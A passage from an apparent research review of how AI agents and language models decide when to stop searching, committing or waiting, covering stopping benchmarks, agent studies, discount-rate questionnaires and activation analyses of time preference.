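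For a model that would otherwise wait four turns, the threshold is 33%, and it is lower still if a wrong guess helps to rule out theories. A wrong guess loses points but usually doesn't end the round, so a longer lookahead favours committing earlier here, whereas in Moser's game it favours committing later. A tester who still read early commitment as short-sightedness would mistake a longer planning horizon for a shorter one.

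Poor calibration makes it even harder to infer a horizon from these results. When models reported 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time. At that accuracy, a guess is worthwhile only if the model would otherwise wait more than eight turns. Most models guessed often at a stated confidence of 80% and rarely below it, which was cautious given their stated confidence but frequently reckless given their actual accuracy. GPT-5.2 was the best calibrated, and its delays are the clearest case of waiting too long. There is no human baseline, so we don't know whether people would do better.

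### Gathering evidence

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, separated the skill of choosing what evidence to gather from the skill of drawing the right conclusion from it. A good stopper needs both. Their game has four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time while the others show red half the time. A player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds and then must name the 90% button. Some buttons are unavailable in some rounds, and the player doesn't know when the game will end.

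Forty-six people played 100 games each, and each model played at least 1,400. People named the right button about 61% of the time, roughly as often as the best model, GPT-5 mini, and well above the 25% expected from guessing. The top quarter of people scored about seven points higher.

To separate skill at gathering evidence from skill at drawing conclusions, the researchers calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have succeeded with the evidence each player had gathered. The gap between this rate and the player's own success rate measures poor conclusions, and the gap between this rate and a near-optimal program's success rate measures poor evidence gathering. Extended reasoning greatly improved the models' conclusions, and the best models equalled or surpassed people at drawing them. It improved their evidence gathering only modestly, and the most skilled people remained clearly better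 at it.

The experimenters decided when each game ended, so the study doesn't measure stopping. It suggests that models are better at judging the evidence they have than at judging which evidence would be useful next. An agent needs the second ability to decide whether more evidence is worth gathering, but choosing a good button might require looking only one step ahead.

Bandit tasks provide similar evidence. In these tasks, a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and must balance trying new options against using the best one so far. *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* reports that reasoning made models explore more like people. Models and people explored to a similar degree in a simple, stable task, but models were worse at seeking out options they needed to learn about when the payoffs changed over time. A bandit task can measure lookahead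 if the tester varies the number of choices left, because information is worth less when there are fewer chances to use it. The paper's comparison concerns stable and changing payoffs rather than lookahead.

### Persistence without progress

In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) examined how long people and models kept working on attempts that ended in failure. Wang reanalysed existing data, including 4,091 human attempts at 400 visual puzzles and the written reasoning of six open-weight models.

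Puzzles that took people longer also tended to produce longer reasoning from the models, but the correlation was weak (0.16 to 0.30). Within the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. The ratio of successful to failed length was about half as large for models as for people. The models' failed attempts also contained more expressions such as "wait" and "actually", even after adjustment for length.

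A second set of puzzles, on intuitive reasoning, showed the same pattern, but a third, on logical relations, did not clearly show it. When Wang analysed the groups separately, successful attempts were longer for both, and each model had made only five to eight errors. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so comparisons within a puzzle are between different models, not between attempts by the same model.

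These models' long failed attempts may not indicate patience, because the models faced no explicit penalty for writing more, while people used their own time. A model that loses nothing by continuing may persist regardless of its planning horizon. To test whether persistence reflects a trade-off, an experimenter could penalize each additional paragraph of reasoning and reward the model for giving up on puzzles it can't solve.

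### Leaving a patch too late

Stopping tasks in ecology often concern food. An animal feeding in a patch finds less and less food and must decide when to leave, but it gains nothing while travelling to the next patch. According to the marginal value theorem, it should leave when its rate of gain in the patch falls to the average rate it can achieve overall, including travel time.

Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built such a task as a video game with two patches. The reward starts near 30 per step and falls by about 1% with every step in the patch. The patches are 3, 5, 7 or 9 steps apart. From these settings, we calculate that the best stay is about 24 steps when the patches are 3 steps apart and about 40 when they are 9 steps apart.

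One of the three trained agents failed to learn. DreamerV2, which learns a model of its surroundings and trains on futures simulated with that model, stayed for close to the optimal time at all four distances but tended to stay slightly too long. PPO, which learns by trial and error without such a model, stayed far too long, and its average stay was longest in the layout where the optimal stay was shortest.

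Leaving a patch brings an immediate loss, so late departures fit a short lookahead, unlike late stopping in Moser's game. An agent that looks no further ahead than the journey never leaves. With patches three steps apart, an agent that looks ten steps ahead leaves after about 34 steps instead of 24. But PPO also wandered and took long routes between patches, which suggests it had learned the whole task poorly. Fonseca and colleagues did not tune either agent's settings and compared only one successful agent of each kind, so the experiment can't show that the world model made the difference.

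DreamerV2's settings also show how hard it is to infer an agent's planning horizon from its design. In training, it imagined only 15 steps at a time, fewer than the best stay in any of the four layouts, but its discount factor of 0.995 corresponds to a horizon of 200 steps under the rule of thumb. The agent could act on consequences beyond the fifteenth step because it had learned to estimate the total future reward from each situation.

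## When working agents stop searching

Agents that look things up, shop or run experiments also have to decide when to stop, but nobody tells them the distribution of results or the value of waiting. A tester can't fit thresholds to their choices as in Moser's game, but can control what they find and observe what makes them stop. Studies of this kind have found agents both searching far too long and giving up far too soon, and lookahead explains little of either error.

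### A source that never helps

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven agents trivia questions and a search tool that the researchers could break. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which held the necessary facts. When broken, the tool returned a paragraph from another question. In some runs the tool never worked. In others it recovered after one to three failures, broke down from the third result on, or worked throughout, so an agent couldn't do well by always giving up on the tool or always continuing to use it. Each agent had eight actions, including its final answer.

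The researchers recorded the agents' judgments separately from their actions. Before an action, they copied the conversation, asked in the copy whether the latest result was useful or useless, and then deleted the copy. The question never appeared in the agent's own conversation, so it couldn't affect what the agent did next.

Every model with recorded judgments called a failing source's results useless 97 to 100% of the time. All of them except Qwen2.5-7B also called a paragraph with the needed facts useful at least 77% of the time when it first appeared, so they weren't simply calling everything useless.

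Even after judging their searches useless five times in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one of them on its own. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right from memory.

The agents had some reason to persist, because the basic prompt left out both the limit of eight actions and the rule that a missing answer counted as wrong. An agent that believes it can search without limit or penalty expects to lose nothing by trying again, whether it looks one search ahead or fifty. But the agents also didn't follow their own forecasts. Zhang and colleagues asked three of the models how likely they were to succeed by continuing and by answering at once. Llama-3.1-8B's forecasts favoured answering at 595 decision points, but it answered at only 32 of them.

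### Stopping on evidence or by the clock

When a source fails from the start, the number of useless results grows with the number of steps, so an agent that always answers on its sixth action looks as though it responded to the evidence.

The time-matched contrast compares runs at the same step to test whether an agent stops because of useless results or because of the number of steps taken. Suppose an agent has seen five results in each of two runs. In the first run, it called all five useless. In the second, it called result two useful and results three to five useless. If a longer streak of useless results makes the agent more likely to stop, it should answer more often in the first run. If only the number of steps matters, it should answer equally often in both. The contrast is the answer rate in runs of the first kind minus the rate in runs of the second kind, averaged over decisions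 after three to six results.

Zhang and colleagues checked the measure on simulated agents alongside a simpler index, which compares the answer rate after four or five failures with the rate after one or two. An agent that always answered on its sixth action scored 0.50 on the index and zero on the time-matched contrast. An agent that answered after five useless judgments in a row scored 0.44 on the index and 0.38 on the contrast.

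The next table gives the contrast for four open-weight models under different prompts. It also gives the success rate of the largest model, Qwen3-32B, averaged over all the ways the source could behave.

| Change to the task | Time-matched contrast | Success of Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.11 to −0.02 | 51% |
| Prompt permits answers from memory | −0.32 to +0.01 | 52% |
| Same, and prompt states the budget | −0.20 to 0.00 | 58% |
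| Prompt permits answers from memory and says to answer after five useless results | −0.31 to +0.09 | 53% |
| Prompt states the budget and a price per search | −0.19 to +0.09 | 58% |
| Software enforces an answer after five useless results | +0.33 to +0.37 | 57% |

A negative contrast means that the agent answers more often when it already has a useful result, which can be sensible. In a separate regression that controlled for this, each additional result judged useless still did not raise the chance that the three small models (7 or 8 billion parameters) would answer.

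The contrast can mistake a very patient agent for one that ignores the evidence. An agent that would stop after seven useless results cannot do so within eight actions, so it also scores zero. Longer runs make this mistake unlikely for two of the models. With 16 actions and a source that never worked, Llama-3.1-8B answered 16 of 300 questions and Qwen3-8B answered 13.

### What a moved deadline shows here

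When the prompt stated the budget, the small models did answer, but mostly on the last action. Raising the budget from eight actions to 16 moved their typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth. They made about twice as many searches on a failing source but succeeded no more often. Qwen3-32B's typical answer moved only from the sixth action to the seventh.

In Moser's game, an agent that adjusts to a new deadline gives some evidence that it is reasoning backward from it. The same adjustment is much weaker evidence here. If searches are free and the source might recover, a perfect planner would wait until its last action to answer, and so would an agent that just answers when the counter of remaining actions reaches one.

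Deducting points for each search separates these agents. If each search loses 0.05 points and a correct answer earns 1, two more searches after the fifth useless result lose 0.10 points. An answer at that point was right about 16% of the time, so it was worth about 0.16 points on average, and waiting uses up more than half of that. Once an agent has given up on the source, a one-step comparison is enough to reveal this loss, yet the small models still answered mostly at the deadline.

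When told the price, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered nearly every question, and its average success rose by 14.5 percentage points, a larger gain than the enforced rule produced. How long the source had been failing still had little effect on its decision to stop. A tester who saw only the score would have concluded that it was weighing the evidence.

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stops tracked the evidence to some extent without help, with a contrast of +0.12. This figure compares sources that failed from the start with sources that failed from the third result, because the researchers hadn't saved most of Sonnet 5's own judgments. The model still ran out of actions on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have made it answer.

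Under the enforced rule, the surrounding software counts the agent's useless judgments and, after five in a row, allows it only to answer. The rule raised average success by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open-weight models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 40% to 51% on sources that never worked, but its gain across all conditions could be due to chance.

Any lookahead in the rule came from the researchers, who chose five by trying several values on practice questions where sources recovered after at most three failures. When they let a source recover after five failures, the rule made the agent give up just before the recovery, and Qwen3-8B's success fell by 21 percentage points.

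### Shoppers that stop on page one

Shopping agents tend to make the opposite mistake. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in nine simulated online marketplaces where one product fits each request best. Each task has two versions with the same products and prices, one without sales tactics and one with eight common ones, such as sponsored placement, rankings that favour certain products, and charges that appear late. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs without the tactics and 17.3% of runs with them.

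Agents fail partly because they stop searching too early. In the hardest tasks, a search returns 2,112 products on 88 pages. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, with high reasoning effort, bought the best product in 90% of control runs, so it can handle a catalogue of that size. With the sales tactics on, it failed in all 50 runs. Each time, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the stated requirements but wasn't the best.

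In another test, the researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, agents looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterward, they looked at it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. Greater visibility alone can't explain the purchases, since agents had usually looked at the product before the move too.

The order in which a request listed preferences also affected the purchase. When a request named two preferences without ranking them, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the inspected product that was best on the first-named preference in 45 of 50 runs. When the order was reversed, it followed the new first preference in 41 of 50.

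Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found an even stronger preference for early options in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market from Microsoft in which customer agents deal with business agents. All the models tested favoured the first proposal they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Per-step myopia would also make agents favour the first proposal, and one way to test for it would be to move the deadline.

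Short lookahead is a poor explanation for stopping on page one. The shopper can return to any product it has seen, and as in the flat hunter's search, recall makes one step of lookahead enough. If the next page costs nothing and might hold something better, an agent that looks one page ahead opens it. GPT-5.6-Sol may have assumed that the first page already showed the best matches, or treated each extra page as a cost nobody had mentioned. Either would produce an early stop at any horizon. (The benchmark is also strict, because it counts the second-best of 2,112 products as a failure, and a busy customer might not.)

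### Quitting after handing in work

Research and coding agents also often stop early even when they have hours left. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 665 runs of seven models on AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. The agents submit work repeatedly, and only the best submission counts. In 66% of runs the agent ended the work itself, typically after using about a third of its time. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro typically used 21% of their time, while GLM-5.2 used all of it.

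To find out what triggers a stop, Zheng and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task at the same moment. Agents tended to stop right after a submission, whether or not it had improved their score. The last submission before a stop was a new best only 26% of the time. In 87% of these stops, the agent said in its final message that the work was complete, and it mentioned time in only 3%.

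Agents that stopped before the deadline would usually have scored higher if they had kept working. Comparable runs that were within five points of the stopped run and kept going gained another 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline. Starting a new attempt whenever the agent quit and keeping the best result added 4.4 points within the same time budget.

A small stopping model shows what a good decision would depend on. Let q be the chance that the next stretch of work produces a new best score, J the average size of the improvement if it does, and c the price of the time. Under the one-step rule, the agent should go on when

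q × J > c.

A long spell without progress lowers q. J depends mainly on headroom, or how far the run's score is below what other runs reach on the task. Suppose two runs have been stuck for an hour, with q = 0.08 and c = 0.5 points. J might be 20 for a run far behind the others, which makes another stretch worth 1.6 points. For a run near the top with J = 4, another stretch is worth 0.32 points, which is less than c, so that run should stop.

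As in Moser's game, continuing is right whenever the one-step rule calls for it. Stopping is right if q × J would be below c even immediately after an improvement. Looking further ahead can help only between these two cases. These agents faced no explicit penalty for taking more time, so a one-step planner that knew it would keep its best score would have continued working as long as any improvement was possible.

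Early stopping also affects scores that people treat as measures of ability. GPT-5.5 ranked last of the seven models in points gained per hour of budget but second in points gained per hour worked, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from sixth to first. A model can therefore do badly on long tasks because it stops early, regardless of how skilled it is or how well it plans.

### Why agents stop late in one job and early in another

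No single planning horizon explains this behaviour. An agent that looked only one step ahead would buy the first acceptable product, but it would also answer immediately when its search tool failed. An agent willing to go through seven useless results to get a useful one later should at least open the second page of a shop's listings.

A likelier explanation is that many agents stop once they have something to hand in, a rule that doesn't require them to estimate what more searching would bring. After a failed search, an agent still has no sourced answer, so it searches again. Once it has found a product that meets the requirements or submitted a program, the job looks finished. This explanation fits the negative contrasts in the retrieval study and the stops after submissions on AutoLab.

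The explanation combines results from different models and tasks, and it has exceptions. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with a source that never worked, up from 11% with reasoning off. It also answered before seeing any genuine result on 47% of questions where the source would have recovered after two failures. Turning reasoning on thus changed the model from stopping too late to stopping too early on the same task. In the card game described earlier, GPT-5.2 held the right theory for several turns before committing to it. In *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi, 2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash stopped optimising code too early both after a big gain and after repeated failures.

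### Changing the stopping rule

Telling a shopping agent to search widely helps less than giving it a specific check to carry out. Li and colleagues tried both on the hardest tasks, where GPT-5.6-Sol had never bought the best product. A prompt with detailed advice raised its success rate to 13.3%. The rate rose to 66.7% with a tool the agent used before buying to justify that it had searched enough and settled the facts. Adding a fixed written summary of the request brought it to 80.0%. In these simulated marketplaces, agents given the advice took nearly as many extra steps as agents given the full set of changes, so extra effort alone doesn't explain the gain. Each percentage comes from only 15 runs. Still, the model went from 0% to 80% without retraining, so it was already able to search further, and a measurement taken before the change would have badly underestimated its horizon.

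Training can also teach an agent to stop based on the information it has gathered. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to decide when a simulated doctor has asked enough questions. They looked for conversations in which a single answer raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points, and labelled that point "stop". They then replaced the decisive question with another that left the chance below 30%, and labelled this version "continue". Both versions are equally long, so the model can't tell them apart by length.

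Before training, the model rarely stopped, no matter how much the patient had revealed. Ordinary fine-tuning on a similar number of examples taught it to stop more often as the conversation got longer, regardless of what the patient had said, which is another case of stopping by the clock. After training on the pairs, it tended to stop when the patient gave the decisive answer. On 102 test conversations, the share of correct decisions rose from 57% to 85%. A version that also learned to write out its reasons made only 66% of these decisions correctly, although the reasons improved its stopping in full conversations.

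In the medical task, the labels depend on how good a diagnosis the model could make from the information already gathered. The model learns to detect when it has enough information, without needing to predict what the next question would reveal. Liu and colleagues also trained models to stop reasoning about maths problems. The labels for that task come from comparing stopping now with continuing, which is closer to estimating a continuation value.

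*Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds lookahead into its labels. The system chooses which tools to give an agent before the agent starts work. It goes down a list that another program has ranked by relevance and decides when to stop. The payoff is 1 if the selection includes every tool the task needs, minus a penalty for each tool selected.

Suppose a task needs the tools ranked first, second and fifth, each tool costs 0.12, and completing the task is worth 1. The first tool alone doesn't complete the task, so a rule that looks one step ahead selects no tools. The net reward is −0.48 after four tools, 0.40 after five and 0.28 after six. A planner at the top of the list therefore has to look five tools ahead to see that continuing is worthwhile. For each point in the list, Feng and colleagues calculate the difference between the reward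 for stopping there and the reward for stopping at the best later point. In training, they use the sign of this difference as the example's label and its size as the example's weight.

On 67 retail customer-service tasks, the system's average payoff was 0.400, compared with 0.352 for a rival method that stops once it is confident enough that the tools so far are sufficient. The best possible stopping points would have given 0.513. In live runs, the agent received an average of 4.4 of the seven lookup tools and completed 67% of tasks. It completed 58% when it had all seven, but the difference could be due to chance.

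A simple classifier decides whether to stop, using the ranking scores, the prices and its position in the list. It doesn't simulate future outcomes when it runs, because the lookahead was used earlier to prepare its training labels. An observer who fitted a planning model to its choices could estimate a long effective horizon even though the program does no planning.

### A threshold with no future behind it

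Some stopping decisions have no later steps at all. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, asked eight models to predict human decisions or behaviour, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and then either to act on the prediction or to pass the case to a person. If an error costs R times as much as passing the case on, and the prediction is right with probability p, acting is cheaper when

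p > 1 − 1/R.

The prompt gave the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases, but at first it gave no costs. GPT-5-mini passed half its cases on when the stated accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. These thresholds would be right if an error cost about 2 and 11 times as much, respectively, as passing a case on. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the fitted threshold was above 100%, which no cost ratio would justify. Model size didn't predict the threshold, and the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations tested.

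With R = 4, the best threshold is 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62% of the time before any change, 64% when the prompt stated the costs, 62% when it could reason at length, and 79% with both. For GPT-5-mini, the combination raised the figure from 65% to 87%. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B to write out the cost calculation brought its figure to nearly 100%, including on a type of task it hadn't trained on. When the accuracy wasn't stated, that figure fell to about 84% because the model made up an accuracy value for the calculation.

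These thresholds range from 53% to over 100%, and lookahead can't explain any of the variation. A similar gap between two agents in a search task could therefore come from caution, poor calibration or the prompt. A tester can check for this with a single offer and a guaranteed 50 points for declining it. An agent that regularly accepts an offer of 45 points in this game has a bias toward accepting that no horizon explains. The tester should measure this bias before fitting a horizon to the agent's choices in a longer game.

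## Patience in stated choices: smaller-sooner against larger-later rewards

Testers can also measure patience without a search task, by asking an agent whether it would rather have $100 now or a larger sum in a year. The agent only has to compare two payments, so how far ahead it can plan hardly matters. Psychologists and economists have long asked people such questions, and several groups have now asked them of language models. Anthropic's model-written evaluations of 2022 included a set labelled "myopic reward". Testers can count how often a model takes the earlier reward to see whether it tends to be impatient, but to estimate a discount rate they need to vary the amounts and delays systematically.

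### From choices to a discount curve

The tester changes the size of the later reward until the agent switches from one option to the other. At this indifference point, the agent values the two rewards equally. Indifference points for several delays trace a discount curve, which shows what fraction of its value a reward keeps after each delay.

Researchers usually fit one of two curves. The exponential curve uses the discount factor g, here per day:

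V = A × g^D,

where A is the later amount, D the delay in days, and V the immediate sum that the agent values equally. The hyperbolic curve is

V = A/(1 + kD),

where a higher k means less patience.

One item in a standard questionnaire offers $31 today or $85 in seven days. An agent that is indifferent between them has

k = (85/31 − 1)/7 ≈ 0.25,

and an agent that prefers to wait has a lower k. The same indifference point gives an exponential discount factor of about 0.87 per day. Both curves value a reward seven days away at 36% of its face value, but they diverge after that. At 28 days the exponential curve gives 2% and the hyperbolic curve 13%.

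A hyperbolic discounter can also change its mind as a reward gets closer. With k = 0.013, it prefers $50 today to $60 in 30 days. If both payments move a year further away, it prefers the $60. An exponential discounter never reverses like this, because the extra year shrinks both values by the same factor. In a stopping task, a hyperbolic discounter might plan to hold out for a good offer and then accept a poor one when it arrives.

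### More patient than people, or less

*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) asked nine models to choose between up to $1,000 now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. A competence test required the models to prefer some money to none and to value rewards less the later they came. Only three models passed, including GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and all three were more impatient than people.

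Newer models look much more patient. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. They asked each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options half the time. The annual interest rate that best fitted each model's choices ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

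They also gave each model a reliability score, which is 1 if its choices match those of an agent that applies the fitted rate perfectly. GPT-5 scored 0.98, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lowest at 0.75. In a separate check, the prompt stated the interest rate that the user wanted, and all 15 models tested followed it at least 94% of the time. The models' choices in the main test are therefore unlikely to be arithmetic mistakes.

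In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used the 27-item questionnaire from which the $31 example comes. They estimated k at 0.0016 for both Claude and Gemini. For comparison, they cite a 1999 study by Kris Kirby and colleagues, which found a k of 0.013 for ordinary adults and 0.025 for people addicted to heroin.

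To make these results easier to compare, the table converts each into the sum in a year that would match $100 today. The calculation, made for this report, treats the interest rates as continuously compounded and extends the hyperbolic curves to a year, though the questionnaire's delays are at most a few months.

| Estimate | Sum in a year that matches $100 today |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, interest rate of 3.8% | $104 |
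| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, interest rate of 11.4% | $112 |
| Claude and Gemini, k = 0.0016 | $158 |
| Qwen3-4B, k = 0.0025 | $191 |
| Human controls, k = 0.013 | about $575 |

The newer models are more patient than people by either method, but Claude and Gemini appear much less patient on the questionnaire than their interest rates suggest. The methods differ, and the model versions may too. Fish and colleagues considered only rates up to 20%, so their method could not have produced an estimate as high as $158. The questionnaire's 27 fixed items can distinguish only a limited number of discount rates, which may be why Claude, Gemini and the small model Qwen3-8B all came out at exactly 0.0016.

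A fixed nuisance cost could also account for part of the gap. Suppose an agent discounts at 5% a year but wants an extra $2 for the trouble of any delayed payment. To give up $100 now, it would need $102.42 in a month, which looks like an annual rate of 29%. Its apparent rate would be 6.9% over one year and 5.3% over five. Short delays therefore make this agent look impatient. Fish and colleagues suggest that Gemini 3 Pro Preview's extra impatience at one month could similarly reflect an expected cost of switching.

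The same nuisance cost can make an exponential discounter look hyperbolic, because its apparent discount rate falls as the delay grows. This could explain earlier evidence, which Fish and colleagues mention, that language models discount hyperbolically. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a multiple of that amount one to 60 months later, a hyperbolic curve fitted its choices closely and an exponential curve fitted them poorly. A hyperbolic curve doesn't by itself show that a model is patient, since a large k gives distant rewards very little weight.

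### Models whose answers follow no curve

A discount rate means something only if the agent wants more compensation for a longer wait. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds for open models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. One set of questions offered a choice between a smaller sum today and about $25, $55 or $85 after 7 to 180 days. In another set, both payments could be in the future. The study then modelled the probability of choosing the later reward as a function of the delay and the percentage premium for waiting.

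Most of the models did not show orderly discounting. Qwen3-4B even accepted a smaller premium for a longer delay. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, which wanted more money for longer waits, although its exact trade-off depended on whether its reasoning was on. Simply fitting a discount rate would still have produced one for the other models.

A model can get a plausible score on the questionnaire even when its choices don't fit a single discount rate. For each of the 27 items, Rios-Sialer and colleagues searched for the later amount at which the model changed its answer, up to 20 times the immediate amount. On the original questionnaire, Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025 and its answers were 89% consistent. In the search, its median k was 0.018, above the human figure, and k for single items reached 0.657.

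When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before choosing, the search found a switching point for only 10 of the 27 items. In one case the model took $31 today over $620 in a week and cited immediate needs. That choice implies a k above 2.7, more than a thousand times the model's questionnaire score. The questionnaire could not have detected this because none of its items pair such a large reward with such a short wait.

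Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models would use a stated deadline. Each model chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. If only outcomes within one, two or five years count, the larger payment comes too late, so even a perfectly patient agent should take the smaller one.

Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose the late payment every time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later variant of Qwen3-4B, chose it about half the time. It mostly picked whichever option came first, and when the researchers swapped the order, it chose the same payment in at most 6% of pairs.

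This suggests that the disorder occurs mainly in small open models, which would fit the high reliability scores Fish and colleagues found in larger ones. However, a model could easily pass the deadline test without comparing dates, by following a fixed rule of taking the early payment for any deadline under ten years. Rios-Sialer and colleagues saw signs of such a rule in the Claude models. Moving the larger payment to three years would reveal this rule, because a model that compares the dates would then choose the larger payment under a five-year deadline.

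### Time preference inside one model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the source of these choices inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They ran the model on two prompts, copied activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) from one run into the other, and recorded when this changed the model's choice. This method and three others pointed to layers 17 to 35, in the middle and upper parts of the network. The attention component of layer 24, which moves information between positions in the text, had an especially strong effect.

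Activations in this region were ordered by time horizon, from seconds to centuries. Where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, they instead formed two separate groups, one for each choice. Adding a suitable vector to the activations at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, but a larger vector made the model's writing worse.

The same model mostly ignored the deadline and picked the first option, so a clear internal representation of time does not mean that the model uses it well. The researchers could also read from this region how reliable a chain of reasoning had been so far, so the region isn't specific to time preference. They studied only this one small model, and the results may not carry over to larger ones.

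### Changing patience with a prompt

If one sentence in the prompt can make a model patient or impatient, the measured discount rate depends on the prompt as much as on the model. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented". Each model then saw eight numbered choices between small sums paid at different dates and gave the number of the first choice where it would take the later payment.

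The list could measure discount factors only between 0.62 and 0.95, so the largest possible shift was 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, came close to it. Some others, including GPT-4o, shifted in the wrong direction, and grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial. DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini also became more patient when the prompt cast them as a finance minister, and less patient when it described a disaster.

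Irrelevant details seem to matter much less. When Fish and colleagues gave the user one of 36 names, the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in interest rates, and the names had no significant effect. So a newer model's default answer can be quite stable under small changes to the prompt, even if an instruction about time would change it a lot.

Assigning a model a role can also have the opposite of the intended effect. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to answer as a patient addicted to heroin, a group that is less patient than average. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it chose the later reward on 22 of the 27 items and explained that waiting might help its recovery. It seems to have drawn on advice about addiction rather than on how such patients choose.

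### What stated patience predicts about stopping

The money in all these experiments is hypothetical, and the model gains nothing by choosing well. Fish and colleagues also asked it to choose for a user. Rates of 4 to 11% a year are roughly what a financial adviser might use, and a model could produce them by comparing the offer with the return on an investment, without being patient or impatient itself. The model also doesn't have to wait for the later reward, because the delay is only described in the prompt, whereas an agent that rejects an offer in a search task has to carry out another step.

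Models' prior knowledge is a further complication. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models often refer to economic theory and well-known experiments in their reasoning. These models may therefore give a textbook answer to a familiar question but act differently in an unfamiliar task.

Cook and colleagues also measured patience with a stopping task. They adapted McCall's job search for open-weight models and inferred discount factors from the offers the models accepted and rejected. The models' choices were harder to reconcile with consistent preferences than their choices in simple games about dividing money, and their preferences were more fragile. As before, a discount factor inferred this way is valid only if the model looks far ahead.

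A direct test would give the same model both the choice task and the stopping task, with the same currency, delays and role. Suppose offers are equally likely to be worth any sum from $0 to $100, looking is free, and the agent can return to earlier offers. As shown earlier, being able to return means that short lookahead doesn't lower the agent's threshold. The threshold formula for McCall's search then predicts when the model will stop, given its stated interest rate.

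| Stated annual rate | Threshold with one offer a week | Threshold with one offer a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | $96 | $76 |
| 5% | $96 | $73 |
| 11.4% | $94 | $61 |

These thresholds are original calculations. The thresholds for the most and least patient models that Fish and colleagues tested barely differ when offers come weekly, but they differ by $15 when offers come yearly. Weekly offers can still reveal a large mismatch between a model's stated rate and its stopping behaviour. For example, if a model states a rate of 5% but accepts $80 when offers come weekly, its behaviour implies a rate of about 128% a year.

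Changing the time between offers would help to explain such a mismatch. A model that applies its stated 5% annual discount rate should lower its threshold from $96 to $73 when that time grows from a week to a year. If it accepts $80 in both cases, it is probably responding to the number of steps rather than the time they represent. The earlier single-offer check would show whether the model is biased toward accepting.

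The tester could then tell the model to be present-oriented and repeat both tasks. If the stated discount rate rises and the threshold falls by about the predicted amount, the questionnaire is a reasonable substitute for the search task, at least in that setting. If only the stated rate changes, the instruction has affected how the model answers questions about money but not when it stops searching.

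In a final version, the agent would have to do real work between offers, such as checking a long document, while the stated delay stayed the same. A model may choose to wait a year if the year passes in one line of text, but accept the first decent offer if waiting means another hour of work.

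## Lookahead measured in reasoning traces and activations

The estimates so far rest on what an agent chooses or says it would choose. For language models, a tester can check a horizon estimated from stopping choices against the model's reasoning or its activations. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers with access to a model's weights can record its activations as it writes.

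### Search trees in a board game

In four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Unlike in Connect Four, a piece can go on any empty square. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play four-in-a-row, each facing every other model four times. They avoided chess because it is so common in training data that models might play from memory.

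Thirteen of the models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, return only summaries of their reasoning. The other 14 produced 9,696 complete reasoning traces. GPT-5 converted each trace into a search tree of the moves the original model explicitly considered, the replies it expected, its answers to those replies, and so on. A person also converted 140 of the traces by hand. GPT-5's trees had the same maximum depth as the hand-made ones in 98.6% of cases and matched them completely in 75%.

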